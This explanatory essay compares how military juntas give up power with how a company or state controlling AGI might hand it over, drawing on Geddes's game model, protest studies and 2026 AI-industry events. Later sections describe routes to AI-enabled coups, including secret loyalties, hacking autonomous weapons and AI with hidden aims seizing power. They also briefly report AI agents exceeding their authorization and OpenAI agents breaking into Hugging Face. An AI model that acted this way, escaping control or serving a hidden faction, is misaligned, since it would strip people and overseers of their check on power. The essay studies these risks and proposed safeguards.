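# Where the analogy between military exits from power and an AGI project's handover breaks down

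## What military rulers and an AGI project would each be giving up

Military rule is government by officers of a country's armed forces, usually after a coup. It has become less common in recent decades. *Military Rule* (Geddes, Frantz and Wright, 2014), a review of political science research on the subject, reports that soldiers still governed 19% of the world's countries in the first decade of this century. Many of these governments ended without being overthrown, when the officers negotiated terms, oversaw an election among civilians and went back to their barracks.

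Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. No existing system clearly meets that definition. If one company or government builds AGI first and keeps it to itself, it might hold more power than any junta has had, and other people would want to know whether anything could get it to give up that power. Scholars of military rule and AGI researchers have studied these questions separately, and nobody appears to have compared the two kinds of exit at length. Any conclusion about AGI drawn from military rulers is therefore an inference, even if the evidence on those rulers is good.

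### How officers leave power

Geddes and colleagues report that military regimes are shorter-lived than both democracies and other dictatorships. This is surprising, because officers who seize a government keep control of the weapons and of the men trained to use them, and an army is more tightly organised than a political party. Military leaders also lose office more often than other autocrats, usually because fellow officers remove them. When an economic crisis or an active opposition puts a military regime under pressure, it often negotiates its exit even though it could use force.

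Officers' preferences explain much of why military rulers give up power. Their careers are in an army that existed before they took over the government, and they value its unity because a divided army fights badly. Governing brings politics into the officer corps, and once factions form, many officers would rather leave office together than stay and split the army. Barbara Geddes has modelled this preference as a game between factions.

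This does not hold for every military dictator. Geddes and colleagues define a military regime as rule by a group of officers who can constrain their leader. Their example is Brazil between 1964 and 1985, where the great majority of officers had supported the coup and continued to consult one another afterwards, most visibly when the presidency was due to change hands. A strongman is a single ruler whom his fellow officers can no longer constrain, such as Idi Amin of Uganda, who had many of them murdered, or General Trujillo of the Dominican Republic.

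Strongmen rarely start out with secure power. Early in a dictatorship, any officer with a few hundred troops could oust the leader, so he has to share out posts and spoils to keep power. Some leaders later reduce this dependence by building a civilian party as a counterweight to the army, or by taking personal charge of the security services. General Pinochet of Chile stayed on active duty and so controlled army promotions and retirements for 16 years, which let him make the army loyal to him within a few years. A strongman also has more to fear from leaving, because he is more likely than other officers to be exiled, imprisoned or assassinated once the regime falls.

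The difference is plain in how regimes end. The table uses the shares that Geddes and colleagues report. Strongmen fall under personalist dictatorships, which also include one-man rule by civilians. A dominant-party regime rules through a single leading party.

| Type of regime | Forced out, 1946–2010 | Followed by democracy | Old rulers ran in the transitional election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military regime | about 43% | nearly 62% | 19% |
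| Dominant-party regime | 64% | under 45% | 83% |
| Personalist dictatorship | over 90% | 36% | 78% |

The last column helps explain the one before it. Rulers who run in the election meant to replace them are much more likely to harass the opposition during it, and officers seldom run.

In the text of their review, Geddes and colleagues count insurgency, popular uprising and invasion as the forced exits that make up the 43%, but the note to their chart adds coups. If coups count, then some of the 43% lost power to other soldiers. The remaining exits were elections and rule changes made by regime insiders, and officers often chose these when a crisis or protest movement was already under way. The figures therefore show how regimes ended, but they are poor evidence that the officers went gladly.

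The choice of dataset matters at least as much. All these shares come from data by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, who code a dictatorship as military only if several senior officers influenced decisions. They count 575 country-years of military rule (one country in one year) between 1946 and 2008. Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland count 1,737 because they include almost any dictator who wears or ever wore a uniform, which puts Amin and the Brazilian generals in the same category.

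Results can reverse depending on whether a study uses the wider or the narrower data. Debs and Goemans, using the wider data, found that military dictators were more likely than others to fare badly after losing office. Studies using the narrower data found the same of personalist rulers. These results are compatible because men with military backgrounds led a little over half of the personalist regimes. Geddes and colleagues warn against expecting a return to barracks in any data that mix military regimes with strongmen. So the claim that soldiers tend to leave power peacefully applies to soldiers whose colleagues could restrain them.

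### What an AGI project is, and what it would hand over

An AGI project is the company, government programme or group of states that first builds AGI and controls it. Some definitions of AGI are more demanding than others. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) defines it as AI that matches or exceeds human capabilities in all cognitive areas. This is somewhat less demanding than the definition above because it leaves out physical work and cost.

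A company currently looks like the probable builder of AGI, because private firms do most AI development. It would be subject to the laws of the state where it is based, and within reach of that state's police and army. Alternatively, a single government could run the project. Hastings-Woodhouse examines a scenario in which the US government takes direct control of all AGI development, possibly through the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence. This might have much the same effect as nationalising the firms without formally doing so, though she notes that the feasibility of such measures is disputed.

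Several states could also build AGI together. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, discusses this option in a set of papers called *The International AGI Project Series* (2026). The best-developed proposal in the series is modelled on Intelsat, the international body that set up the first global network of communications satellites. The United States would run the project day to day, and the other members would have real influence over a small number of decisions.

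In a handover, the project gives up exclusive control of its AGI to an elected government, an international body or many separate holders. The simplest way would be to pass on the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, because anyone with the weights and enough computers can run it. In public debate in late 2026, "handover" can also mean people giving AI systems the power to decide. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, was using it that way when he rejected a "'handover' of society to AI", in a post that Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes. The blogger thezvi discusses the same idea in *Being Against Handoverism* and reprints a denial by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that he favours it. The first meaning is the one comparable to a junta's exit, because power passes from one group of people to another.

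How much an AGI project would give up depends on who runs it and who receives the AGI. A company that gives its model weights to its own country's elected government is the closest parallel to a junta making way for civilians. A government programme already belongs, on paper, to an elected government, so handing over to that government would mean that the officials who run the AGI accept the authority of the legislature, the courts and whoever wins the next election. If the programme gave its AGI to an international body, the whole country would lose an advantage over other countries, which does not happen when an army returns to barracks. Publishing the weights would spread them most widely and would be very hard to reverse.

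The two exits also differ in what the rulers keep. Officers who leave office lose the ministries and the power to make law, but they keep their ranks, their chain of command and their weapons. An AGI project that made a handover would lose sole possession of the system its power rested on. If it kept a copy of the weights, it would be closer to the officers' position, with some of the means of a comeback. This reasoning follows from the definitions, and nobody has tested it. It suggests that the project would give up more than a junta usually does, and that evidence from juntas may therefore overstate the chances of an AGI handover.

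### Whether the project would have such power at all

A project can only give back power that it holds. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that an AGI project might hold a great deal. Its author describes the short note as closer to work in progress than to a finished publication.

The argument assumes that alignment is achievable, meaning that builders can make an AGI behave as they intend. They then have to decide who has the final say when the system's written principles are unclear or need changing. The most obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would then control the AGI and, by default, the project's later systems. The next step in the argument is an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. If the explosion is large enough, AGI quickly leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

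The project would then have what Forethought calls a decisive strategic advantage, a large enough lead for complete world domination unless others check it in time. It might automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very rapidly, disarm the other military powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a rival system. Forethought admits that these examples are speculative. The project could still publish its models or give the weights to political leaders, "but that would be the project's choice".

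Anything like this would require a jump in capability that is fast enough to leave rivals and governments no time to respond, and sustained, because a burst of progress that soon levels off leaves a smaller lead. The jump would also have to be concentrated, meaning the project can go through it without relying on outsiders who might refuse or bargain. Forethought considers an intelligence explosion fairly likely, but says only that present evidence cannot rule out one that is very fast, very sustained and very concentrated. Much of the argument's force depends on that more modest claim.

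Forethought thinks a company is the kind of AGI project least likely to become a world government, because its home government starts with far more hard power, can monitor the company, and can take it over by force or threaten to. A government's project faces no stronger power at home, but other countries could still threaten war or withhold components needed to make chips until they obtained the model weights. A coalition would be harder to pressure, since it would be militarily stronger and might contain the whole chip supply chain.

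A state can check a company only if it is watching closely. The US Congress has passed no law that broadly regulates AI (KUNR, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026), and the outside reviews of AI companies' work that the White House secured in September 2026 depend on a voluntary accord. A government can change its mind quickly when it feels threatened, but under the fast scenario it would have to do so for the check to work.

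Such power may plausibly never arise. The first possibility on Forethought's own list is that bottlenecks slow AI progress, competitors soon catch up, AI affects the wider world slowly and existing governments cope. A project in that world would have customers and rivals, as large technology firms do now, but no monopoly to give up, so the comparison with military rulers would lose most of its relevance.

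As of December 2026, the leading AI models are close together. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon just behind. No single national or international AGI project is publicly known. The US "Super Intelligence Force", which President Trump announced in October, is a task force with 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and the federal role, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The six firms in the September accord remain separate companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December they and the White House set dates for outside auditors, internal controls and reviews by board committees.

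This closeness is some evidence that rivals catch up, but weaker evidence than it may seem. An index of released models leaves out the ones companies keep internal, and according to an Axios report that thezvi quotes, leading firms are developing models that some employees consider too powerful ever to release. Forethought's argument also concerns a later stage, when AI does most of the research on AI. A lead of a few index points could then widen quickly, or close quickly if the followers had also automated their research, and we can't tell which from today's rankings.

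If a project did gain such power, it is unclear which row of the table it would belong in. Forethought thinks a privately built AGI will by default answer either to the chief executive or to the company's system of governance. A project whose board can overrule its chief executive somewhat resembles a military regime. But Forethought also warns that a chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it or start ignoring it once AGI exists. An officer becomes a strongman in much the same way, when he no longer has to bargain with his colleagues. More than nine in ten personalist dictatorships had to be forced out. Forethought prefers a project that includes several governments, partly because the others could resist if one turned authoritarian.

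### The five differences in question

In the more favourable case, the project's leaders can still restrain one another. The reasons that led military officers in that position to give up power may or may not apply to them, and each raises a question about the project.

1. Officers rule through soldiers, and soldiers can refuse an order. Would an AGI project depend on anybody who could refuse?
2. Officers have left office to keep the army in one piece. Would a quarrel among a project's leaders push them towards a handover, or towards a fight over who keeps the AGI?
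3. Economic trouble has driven military regimes to negotiate. Would a project with AGI still need an economy that other people run?
4. The barracks are there for officers to go back to, with the career and standing that go with them. What would the members of an AGI project go back to?
5. An army can obey a new commander. Could an AGI pass to a new holder and go on working without the people who made it?

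## Whether force depends on people who can refuse

Rulers who govern by force need people to use it for them. When a general wants a crowd cleared from the capital, his order goes down through senior officers, unit commanders, lieutenants and sergeants to recruits with rifles. In many armies these recruits come from the same districts as the protesters, and some may have relatives in the crowd. If enough of them refuse to fire, the general cannot clear the crowd.

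Recruits can't easily refuse orders. According to a Belfer Center analysis of Middle Eastern armies, low-ranking soldiers have different interests from their commanders, since they may have little chance of promotion and are the ones who shoot and are shot at. But the chain of command makes them much less free to act on those interests. A soldier can expect punishment if he disobeys alone, but is much safer if his whole unit disobeys with him. Grewal (2023), in *Military Repression and Restraint in Algeria*, therefore treats the choice as a coordination game, in which each soldier's decision depends partly on what he expects the others to do. This suggests that an army can look obedient until the order comes and then suddenly stop obeying.

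Geddes and colleagues report that officers fear their subordinates will disobey an order to fire on civilians, and that most regular officers dislike domestic repression. If soldiers publicly refused such an order, everyone would see that the rulers cannot rely on their own army. Officers therefore tend to leave repression to the police or to special security units. The risk of disobedience is also one plausible reason why military regimes facing mass opposition so often negotiate.

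A junta can get around reluctant soldiers without leaving office, as Chile's did after the 1973 coup. At first, regional commanders decided how to treat the new government's opponents. Some killed many suspected leftists, others followed the old legal rules and treated prisoners humanely, and a few resisted a mission that Pinochet sent to impose a harder line. The junta could not control its commanders, and their disagreement threatened the army's unity, so it moved repression to a separate, centralised security service. Argentina's military regime of 1976 to 1983 was unusual in spreading repression across many regular units and officers.

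Soldiers' reluctance does not make military regimes gentle. Davenport's research, which Geddes and colleagues review, found that military regimes torture, execute and imprison people about as much as other dictatorships do, except dominant-party regimes, which do so less. The reluctance matters most when a crowd is too large for the police and the security service to control.

In Serbia in 2000, soldiers' unwillingness to shoot people protesting a fraudulent election helped bring down Slobodan Milošević. Geddes and colleagues think the Egyptian army arguably removed Hosni Mubarak in 2011 because it faced the same choice about whether to shoot protesters. In some African countries, the army first intervened in politics when a civilian dictator ordered it to suppress demonstrations and officers overthrew him instead. None of these rulers led a military regime in the strict sense, so the cases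 show a limit on rulers in general. A junta depends on its soldiers at least as much, but is better placed to judge what they will do.

### What follows when an army holds its fire

Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018), in *Mass Protests and the Military*, studied rulers who had little left to protect them except the army. They started with 79 mainly nonviolent campaigns against autocratic governments between 1946 and 2014, and kept the 40 in which the authorities had already used at least a medium level of repression. The table counts the outcomes in their list of cases.

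| What the army did | Cases | Ruler gone within a year | Transition to democracy within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used large-scale force | 19 | 12 | 5 |
| Withheld force or backed the protesters | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Staged a coup | 6 | 6 | 2 |

Armies obeyed more often than they refused, but rulers usually fell either way. The army's choice mattered much more for what came next, since most refusals led to democracy and most crackdowns did not. Some of this difference may have other causes, because soldiers are probably more willing to abandon a ruler who is already failing.

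The sample also leaves out rulers who expected disobedience and made a deal before the crisis got that far. If there were many of them, the table understates how much the fear of refusal limits rulers.

Several of the cases involve military rulers. In Venezuela in 1958, parts of the armed forces cracked down violently for Marcos Pérez Jiménez, who had used his security forces to monitor the regular army. Other soldiers mutinied, and he fled abroad. Croissant and colleagues also count Argentina in 1982 as a refusal. Units of the same army had carried out the regime's repression a few years earlier, but that did not guarantee the army would obey again.

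### Whether conscripts refuse more often

If soldiers refuse because they identify with the crowd, conscripts should refuse more often than volunteers. Conscripts come from the whole population, serve for a short time and keep their civilian friends. Researchers have tested this in several ways and reached different conclusions.

Cebul and Grewal (2022), in *Military Conscription and Nonviolent Resistance*, found support for the idea that force depends on people who can refuse. They ran an online survey experiment during Algeria's mass protests of 2019, known as the Hirak. Algerians who were reminded that conscripts make up much of the army expected less repression and said they were more willing to protest. Cebul and Grewal also compared countries from 1945 to 2013. After controlling for other likely causes, they found that conscription roughly doubled the likelihood that a nonviolent campaign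 would begin in a given year. Conscription was also associated with more defections by security forces. Their main results concern what protesters expect soldiers to do, and those expectations could be wrong.

In *Divided loyalty*, Johnson and Margulies (2025) identified more than 36,000 days of protest events in 168 countries between 1997 and 2015 and recorded whether and how soldiers responded. They found no evidence that conscript armies were less likely to use violence. Governments with conscript armies were also more likely to send soldiers against protests, which is the opposite of what should happen if rulers distrust conscripts.

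The two results may be compatible, because most days of protest don't threaten a government. A conscript may help to disperse a small demonstration and still refuse to fire on half the city. But Johnson and Margulies use the more direct measure, and their result makes it hard to claim that conscription alone protects a population.

Grewal's own survey of Algerian soldiers suggests that the circumstances matter more. He recruited respondents through Facebook advertisements during the Hirak and removed people whose answers suggested they had not served, which left 2,235 current and former military personnel. They are unlikely to represent the whole army, partly because soldiers without internet access could not take part. Asked whether the military would obey an order to repress the protesters, 73.5% said it would refuse and 10.5% said it would agree. Conscripts and volunteers did not differ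 overall in their answers.

Conscripts and volunteers did differ in an experiment within the survey. Some respondents first read a reminder of the protesters' chant that the army and the people are brothers. Conscripts who read it became about 10 percentage points more likely to expect restraint, and volunteers about 8 points less likely. Senior officers responded more to whether the protests were peaceful. Those who saw the Hirak as entirely nonviolent were about 35 points more likely to expect restraint than those who saw some violence in it.

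These expectations proved correct. The army never fired on the Hirak, though it had killed hundreds of people during protests and riots in 1988. Grewal attributes the change mainly to the protesters' peaceful and friendly tactics and to soldiers' regret over the civil war of the 1990s. *Disaggregating Defection*, a study of different kinds of disloyalty in security forces, also finds that nonviolent campaigns are more likely to set off large-scale loyalty shifts, though they do not encourage every kind of disloyalty.

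Soldiers' ability to refuse orders limits rulers, but rulers can weaken that limit by choosing carefully whom they recruit. In 2011 Bahrain's monarchy used its Sunni army against mostly Shia protesters and put the protests down even though they were peaceful. In Syria the core of the army came from President Assad's own Alawite minority and stayed loyal, although some conscripts deserted.

### Replacing the people who might refuse

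Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could remove a leader's dependence on people who can refuse. Even dictators now need soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can all withhold their help. If AI systems did these jobs, a leader could have them built to obey only him. He could then order an attack on a crowd without worrying that the order would be refused, and a general strike would put much less pressure on him.

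A leader with a loyal AI workforce would also need fewer human allies. In the cases Croissant and colleagues studied, a ruler who fell despite an obedient army usually did so because people in his own coalition turned against him. Forethought expects that a leader with such a workforce could eventually replace those people too.

The argument assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design and cyber offence, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. This technology did not exist when Forethought published the argument in April 2025. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and might cost less than $1 with mass production. It accepts that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task. Military AI in 2025 followed instructions, and human operators were responsible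 for keeping its use legal.

Armies would also have to buy these systems, and generals have good reason to be wary of weapons that might be turned against them. Forethought expects competition with rival states to overcome this caution. In one of its scenarios, a head of state insists during an international crisis that new military robots obey him as commander-in-chief, and nobody settles whether the robots should put his orders or the law first. Only part of the army would need to adopt the systems, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

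A company has no such authority over its country's army and would need another way to control it. It might hack the army's autonomous weapons, but it would have to seize or disable many of them at once, which requires much better cyber capability than the defenders have. This would be easier if one developer's AI had designed most of the systems, since they would probably share weaknesses. Before the army bought the systems, a developer could also give them a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to serve one person or group.

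All of these routes depend on an army that has already automated some of its fighting. The remaining route in Forethought's analysis is to build a new force quickly and secretly, using automated factories with no workers who might report it. That seems the hardest to carry out, because a factory needs land, power and materials, and someone outside might notice.

The argument also assumes that the machines would obey. In 2026 several AI laboratories found that their own agents had exceeded their authorization, so a leader could not count on obedience. That doubt might make him hesitate, as doubts about recruits make officers hesitate, but it protects the public much less. Recruits often refuse because they sympathize with the crowd, and an AI system that disobeys may have no such sympathy. Forethought describes a case in which AI systems with hidden aims help someone seize power and later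 take it for themselves.

### Who would defend an AGI project

An AGI project might have no armed force when it succeeds. AGI could control robots, but someone would have to build them first. Until then, a company would rely on its home state's police and soldiers to protect its data centres, and any large use of force would depend on people who could refuse orders.

The company might not feel the pressure that officers feel. A junta has to control a population, so a crowd it cannot clear is a direct threat to its rule. A company that simply kept its AGI to itself would not need to fire on anyone, because it could leave protesters outside its offices while the system kept running.

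The company would need force only if the state came to take the AGI away. Soldiers would probably find an order to occupy a building and remove some engineers much easier to obey than an order to shoot their neighbours. The threat to the company would come from soldiers' willingness to obey, so the comparison with juntas works poorly for a company. A handover could still follow if the state was prepared to send troops and the company knew it.

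A government's project would be closer to a junta. If the government's leaders used AGI to stay in office after losing an election, they would still need police, soldiers and officials to enforce their decisions, and those people could refuse, as soldiers did in Serbia. Fear of refusal could then push the leaders towards a settlement, as it does military officers.

That pressure would weaken as AI took over the work. Civil servants can now delay an order they think illegitimate, refuse it or tell the press. Forethought warns that replacing them with AI would remove this check, most dangerously in bodies such as electoral commissions. AI could also help a government watch and censor its opponents and decide which of them to prosecute. A leader with these tools might stop most protests before they grew large enough to require the army, so human refusal could lose much of its value well before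 robots replaced any soldiers.

### Building refusal into the AI

Automation need not remove the check if developers build it into the machines. Forethought recommends training AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone break it, including in a coup. Some writers call this approach law-following AI. Military robots trained this way would refuse an unlawful order to attack a parliament, whoever gave it.

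Forethought suggests further protections in case the training fails:

- Several officials would have to approve an order to a large group of autonomous weapons, and a court might be able to veto it.
- Armies would buy their AI from several independent developers, so that no single developer could subvert the whole force.
- Autonomous weapons might never fire on a country's own citizens, which would leave any human uprising to human soldiers.
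- People would keep a remote off-switch that worked independently of the AI's own judgment.

Forethought tentatively proposes keeping robots away from domestic uprisings, which would leave soldiers almost as free to refuse as they are now. It says the proposal could go wrong in unusual cases.

It is hard to specify what it means for an AI system to obey the law when people disagree about what the law is. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may each claim legal authority, and the system may not know enough to judge between them. A leader could use other AI systems to prepare a convincing legal case for his orders. Human soldiers face the same uncertainty, but they reach different conclusions, and a commander cannot count on persuading all of them. Copies of a single model would probably respond alike, so an argument that worked on one might work on the whole force.

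An AGI project would also write the rules for its AI and could rewrite them, whereas a junta cannot decide how its recruits feel about a crowd. Forethought notes that employees at AI companies already have access to versions of their models with few safety guardrails, and that a chief executive could demand the same access to later, more powerful ones. It proposes outside audits, security measures that bind even senior executives, and government contracts whose terms neither side can change alone. These measures would give other people a say in what the AI refuses to do, which the project's leaders would otherwise decide alone.

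Even a reliable law-following AI would not bring about a handover unless the law required one. A company that kept its own model weights would not normally be breaking the law, so its AI would have no reason to object. If a legislature or a court ordered the company to give up exclusive control, the AI should refuse to help the company's leaders evade the order, for instance by hiding a copy of the weights. The leaders would then have to find people willing to help, or use a version of the AI that was not bound to follow the law.

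## Whether a split inside the ruling group forces an exit

Even when the soldiers obey, a junta can fall apart because its members disagree about policy, who should lead, or whether to stay in government. Military regimes often don't survive such disagreements, though other dictatorships usually do. Geddes (1999) gives the best-known explanation in *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?*, a review of research on how authoritarian governments end.

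### Why officers would rather leave together

Officers' class, ethnic background and politics vary from country to country, so Geddes makes no general claim about which policies they will support. The scholars she reviews agree that most professional soldiers value the survival and effectiveness of the armed forces above anything else, so they want discipline, a clear hierarchy, enough money for recruits and weapons, and freedom from civilian interference. Few joined the army hoping to govern. The worst outcome for the army is a civil war in which one part of it fights another, and rebuilding trust afterwards can take decades.

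In some countries, such as Nigeria and Panama, the army became a standard route to personal wealth. Geddes assumes that officers there care a great deal about money, and that for some it matters most. But even those officers have a reason to keep the army united, since a broken army may offer few chances to get rich.

Geddes compares the officers' position to a game economists call Battle of the Sexes. One member of a couple prefers the cinema and the other prefers the opera, but each would rather go out together than alone. Officers disagree about whether to govern, but almost all of them want the army to act together. In her example, a majority faction prefers the barracks and a minority prefers to govern. The first number in each cell is the majority's payoff and the second is the minority's. Only the order of the numbers matters.

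| | Minority governs | Minority in barracks |
|---|---|---|
| **Majority governs** | 4, 5 | 0, −10 |
| **Majority in barracks** | 3, −20 | 5, 4 |

If the minority tries to seize power alone, it fails, and its members may face a court martial or execution. The majority also loses something, because the attempt weakens the army and gives a nervous civilian government reason to interfere in promotions. If the majority governs against the minority's wishes, the minority faces a purge. The majority wins office but gets a payoff of 0, because a weakened army makes it harder to keep power and the officers it dismissed may plot against it.

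The game has two stable outcomes, in which neither faction can do better by changing only its own choice. When both govern, withdrawing alone would lower the majority's payoff from 4 to 3 and the minority's from 5 to −10. When both are in the barracks, taking power alone would lower the majority's payoff from 5 to 0 and the minority's from 4 to −20. So the army tends to stay in government or in the barracks until something leads both factions to change their choice.

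One faction can cause that shift by moving first, provided it convinces the others that most of the army will follow. In Spain in 1981, a small group of officers seized the parliament and expected the rest to go along. King Juan Carlos telephoned senior commanders to say he would resist. Some obeyed him out of loyalty, but others took his opposition as a sign of what their colleagues would do, and the coup failed. Officers who want the army out of government sometimes move first too, by staging a bloodless coup against the ruling faction and then negotiating with civilians.

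A serious split makes it much harder for the factions to keep governing together. If they can't, they have to fight for sole power or leave. The majority gets a payoff of 5 from a joint exit and at most 3 if the factions act separately. Even the minority, which would most like to govern, prefers the 4 it gets from returning to the barracks together to the −10 or −20 it gets if the factions act separately. This is why Geddes expects most officers to choose the barracks once rivalry threatens the army's unity.

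### How well the explanation fits

Geddes tested her argument on 163 authoritarian regimes that lasted at least three years. Military regimes lasted about nine years on average, personalist ones about 15 and single-party ones almost 23. The regimes excluded by the three-year minimum were mostly brief military governments, so the true gap is probably wider. This pattern supports her explanation only indirectly, because how long a regime lasted doesn't show why the officers left. Military rulers might also fall sooner because they are bad at winning civilian support.

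Some transitions began with protest instead of a split. Bratton and van de Walle's study of 42 African countries, which Geddes discusses, found that pressure for change came more often from below, while rulers resisted for as long as they could. Several East European governments also agreed to negotiate mainly because of popular protest. Geddes replies that rule by the military as an institution was less common in those regions, and that her argument about splits applies to military regimes. In most of the Latin American cases, large protests came after the exit had begun.

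Geddes's reply keeps the theory defensible by narrowing it. Protest or an economic crisis may still cause the split among the officers, and she accepts that outside pressure is sometimes decisive. The narrower theory is harder to apply to AGI. If a project's leaders don't care about unity as officers do, there is little reason to expect their quarrels to end in a handover.

A foreign enemy might also keep the factions together. *International conflict, military rule, and violent authoritarian breakdown* (2019) conjectures in a note that officers of every faction may put up with a government they dislike because they think the country is safer under military rule. The study's main finding is instead about violent collapse. It estimates that a military regime outside any long-running international rivalry has a 5.8% chance each year of collapsing with at least one death, compared with 0.6%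 for a regime within such a rivalry. The proposed reason is that a threatened country will still need its army, so officers can expect to keep some influence after they leave office.

International rivalry could hold an AGI project together or make it easier for people to leave. Its leaders could tell unhappy colleagues that a quarrel would help China, and some would probably accept this as a reason to stay. But a government that feared China would also want the project's experts after a handover, so they might be less afraid to leave.

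### A majority that can rule alone

In Geddes's game, the majority gets 0 for ruling alone because it needs the minority. The majority in an AGI project might not need the minority if AI could do the minority's work. To see what difference this makes, we can change that payoff from 0 to 6 and leave the others unchanged. This version is an illustration, not part of Geddes's work, and the 6 is not an estimate.

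| | Minority keeps power | Minority gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| **Majority keeps power** | 4, 5 | 6, −10 |
| **Majority gives it up** | 3, −20 | 5, 4 |

The majority now does better by keeping power whatever the minority does. Keeping power gives the majority 4 instead of 3 if the minority stays, and 6 instead of 5 if the minority leaves. The minority can work this out, and it prefers 5 inside the project to −10 outside, so it stays too. The joint exit is no longer stable, and the only stable outcome is that both factions keep power.

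The majority ends up with 4, although it would get 5 if both factions left. It can't reach that outcome because of a commitment problem. Nobody would believe its promise to leave, since it would get 6 by staying once the minority had gone.

The threshold is 5, the majority's payoff from leaving together. If ruling alone is worth less than that, both original outcomes remain stable. If it is worth more, the joint exit is no longer stable. So a project can pass the threshold even when the minority is still useful to it, as long as the majority would rather lose the minority than lose power.

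The minority's payoff of −10 fits a purged officer better than an engineer, who can resign and find another well-paid job. If resigning were worth more than 5 to the minority, it would leave, and the majority would carry on alone, so the project would still keep its AGI.

Personalist dictatorships are in a similar position. Geddes explains that the ruler's circle lives largely off illicit profits, and each member may get a bigger share if the circle shrinks. Anyone the ruler pushes out may face poverty, exile or prison. So even if the circle splits, neither faction has much reason to leave office voluntarily.

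Officers who plan a coup often see the danger that one of them will take personal control, and they try to prevent it. Argentina's armed forces spent months before their 1976 coup negotiating how to share power, but their first president still tried to back out of an agreement to rotate the office. In Chile, the other members of the junta thought Pinochet was a safe choice because he seemed wooden and respectful of rules. Brazilian officers chose General Castello Branco in 1964 for much the same reasons and, unlike Pinochet, he did not take personal control.

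Dictators also often build a civilian party as a counterweight to the army. Geddes and colleagues report that about 60% of those who seized power by force later created a party or allied with an existing one. Regimes whose military leaders created a party lasted three times as long on average as those without one. But a party's members want jobs and favours, and some may become rivals. AI workers might need neither pay nor promotion, so an AGI project's leaders could become less dependent on their colleagues than a strongman can. This is a difference of degree, because officers could never reliably restrain a strongman.

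### What staff at AI companies can threaten

AI companies have not obviously passed the threshold. They still need people with rare skills, and Brookings' *Researchers united* argues that this gives researchers unusual influence over their employers. A company can't quickly replace someone whose doctorate took years. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that departures also interrupt projects and unsettle remaining staff.

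OpenAI's staff used this influence in November 2023, after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned and reinstated him. He returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Investors had also pressed for his return, so the staff weren't solely responsible for it. But if the employees had left, the board would have controlled a company worth very little.

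The staff's victory weakened the body that was supposed to restrain the chief executive. In a junta, the equivalent would be troops forcing the other generals to reinstate a leader they had just removed. Staff with great leverage over a company can use it to strengthen one person's hold on power, so the 2023 threat is poor evidence that they would use it to bring about a handover.

In July 2026, employees of several leading AI companies warned in a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that automated AI research could produce systems faster than anyone could understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing progress. The statement had 1,134 signatures on its first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026).

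The statement's signatories did not threaten to leave. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that they also did not ask any company to slow down at that point. One outside expert told Nolan that they wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party's support. Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI all signed. Because so many leaders signed, the statement is evidence that staff and management agreed, not evidence of what staff could force management to do.

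Its effects are hard to separate from those of a hack earlier that month, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reprints a company statement in which OpenAI endorsed work on tools for pacing AI. In September, Altman followed Anthropic in promising outside evaluators more access. The White House accord signed that month did not provide the pacing tools that the letter's signatories had asked for.

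Another letter in 2026 came closer to a split. Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies were reportedly negotiating for a deal that Anthropic had rejected over such limits, so the staff were opposing something their own management might want.

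Staff also have some influence before they join. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that when recruits chose the company for a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the firms they turned down. He says those firms usually become more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks this usually does good, but worries that candidates may name the practice mainly to seem a good fit.

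Single employees are much easier to do without. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October 2026, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack. They say the company punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute. In an open letter, they said the way OpenAI handled their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. A research executive told staff that OpenAI does not fire people for raising concerns, in a memo quoted in The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*.

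Whoever is right about the dismissals, OpenAI can manage without three researchers far more easily than without 700 employees. Staff therefore face the same coordination problem as soldiers deciding whether to disobey. If employees become afraid to talk openly, they will find it harder to learn how many colleagues agree with them.

### How long the threat will work

A threat to resign loses its force as AI takes over the work. *AI safety has 12 months left*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that staff have leverage only while companies struggle to replace them, and that the shortage of safety researchers could end within 12 to 18 months. That timeline is a guess about safety research alone, and a company might depend on other staff for longer.

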